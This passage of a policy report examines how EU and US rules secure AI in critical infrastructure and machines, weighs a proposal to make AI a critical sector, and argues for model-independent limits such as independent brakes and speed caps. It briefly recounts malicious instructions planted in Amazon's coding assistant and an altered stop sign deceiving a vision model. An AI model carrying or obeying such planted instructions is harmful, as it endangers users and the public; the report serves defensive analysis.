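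NIS2 generally applies only to organisations with at least 50 employees or more than 10 million euros in turnover and assets, so a small waterworks may be exempt unless its government decides otherwise. The sectors it covers do not include ordinary road freight. Under a separate directive, operators that governments identify as critical must also prepare for physical disruption, for example by arranging alternative supplies.

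### American guidance and a proposed new sector

In the United States, binding rules depend heavily on the sector. Operators of the high-voltage grid must follow mandatory cybersecurity standards, and makers of connected medical devices must give the regulator a plan for handling vulnerabilities. Rules for water systems are weaker. In 2023, after several states and water associations sued, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a requirement for states to check the cybersecurity of these systems.

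Official advice on AI is broader but voluntary. In 2025 guidance, CISA and its foreign partners advise plant operators to decide whether they need AI, keep people responsible for safety decisions, and plan for the AI to fail. They also recommend sending plant data out to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access to the plant, and they warn against leaving safety decisions to language models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general framework for managing AI risks and has been working on guidance for critical infrastructure.

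*The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. One federal agency would then coordinate the sector's protection, and a 2022 law would require AI companies to report incidents. The paper also recommends minimum security standards.

The group's best argument is that many services depend on a few AI models. It describes how an attacker put malicious instructions into an official version of Amazon's coding assistant, an extension with 964,000 installations, in July 2025. The instructions did not run because they contained an error. The case involved office software, not machines, but it shows that an attacker can get harmful instructions into a widely used official AI product.

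There are serious objections to a separate sector for AI. In 2024, the White House decided against one for space systems because, officials explained, they were already part of many different sectors, as AI is. ARI replies that space had existing regulators, whereas no authority deals with the risks of AI on the necessary scale. It also argues that poisoned training data and stolen models are unlike the dangers in other sectors.

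Designating a new sector would not by itself produce good risk assessments. None of the 17 assessments the GAO reviewed measured the level of risk, although they covered sectors designated long before. The proposal concentrates on companies whose main purpose is to develop or run AI. It could protect the model in a hospital robot, but the hospital would remain in another sector, and a freight company's cameras and brakes would be outside the new sector.

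### Limits that do not depend on the model

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes current best practice for AI agents as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. Engineers can apply this to machines by putting a simpler device between the model and the equipment. A motor controller can cap a robot's speed, for example, and a separate sensor can cut its power when somebody comes too close.

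Suppose an independent emergency brake prevents 99 out of 100 injuries at the altered stop sign. The chance of harm per passage falls from 4.5 to 0.045 per cent, even if the vision model is as easy to deceive as before. But if the brake relies on the same camera and the attack deceives both systems, the chance may stay at 4.5 per cent. A brake with its own sensor is also of little use if an intruder can switch it off over the network. The Triton attackers targeted a plant's safety controllers, so safety controllers also need protection.

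A speed cap reduces the damage when all other safeguards fail. At 30 km/h, a truck has 36 per cent of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. EU law requires speed limiters in heavy trucks, but they allow up to 90 km/h, which is too fast to protect pedestrians in a shopping street.

Stopping is usually safe for a factory robot, but not for a robotaxi with attackers around it or for a pump that supplies a hospital. A public service needs a way to continue without the AI, often with trained staff operating the equipment by hand. Asking a person to approve the AI's decisions is a weaker safeguard. ARI cites a review of 74 studies in which people supervised less carefully once an automated system had given them an answer.

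| Limit | What EU rules require |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | The Machinery Regulation requires one on most machines. The AI Act requires a way for people to stop high-risk AI where appropriate. |
| Restricted movement | Under the Machinery Regulation, self-learning control systems must keep a machine within its defined task and space. |
| Backup operation | NIS2 requires plans to keep services running, but not specifically by hand. The AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. |

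### Who falls outside the rules

The largest gap in these rules concerns machines already in use. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report attacks on older robots, but not to rebuild those robots to the new standards. An owner can keep using an insecure robot for years, and if its manufacturer has gone out of business, nobody may be left to repair it.

Suppliers of ordinary data can also fall outside the rules. NIS2 requires a grid operator to consider the security of its direct suppliers, but the company that sells it weather data may have no security duties of its own. The operator would then have to require security measures in the contract or check the temperature data it receives against another source.

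The freight company decides where and when its trucks drive, but it has few duties before an attack. German law requires it to maintain and supervise the trucks, and traffic law requires them to be roadworthy. But if the manufacturer got the truck approved without a second sensor, none of the EU rules described here would require the company to add one to protect the pedestrian.
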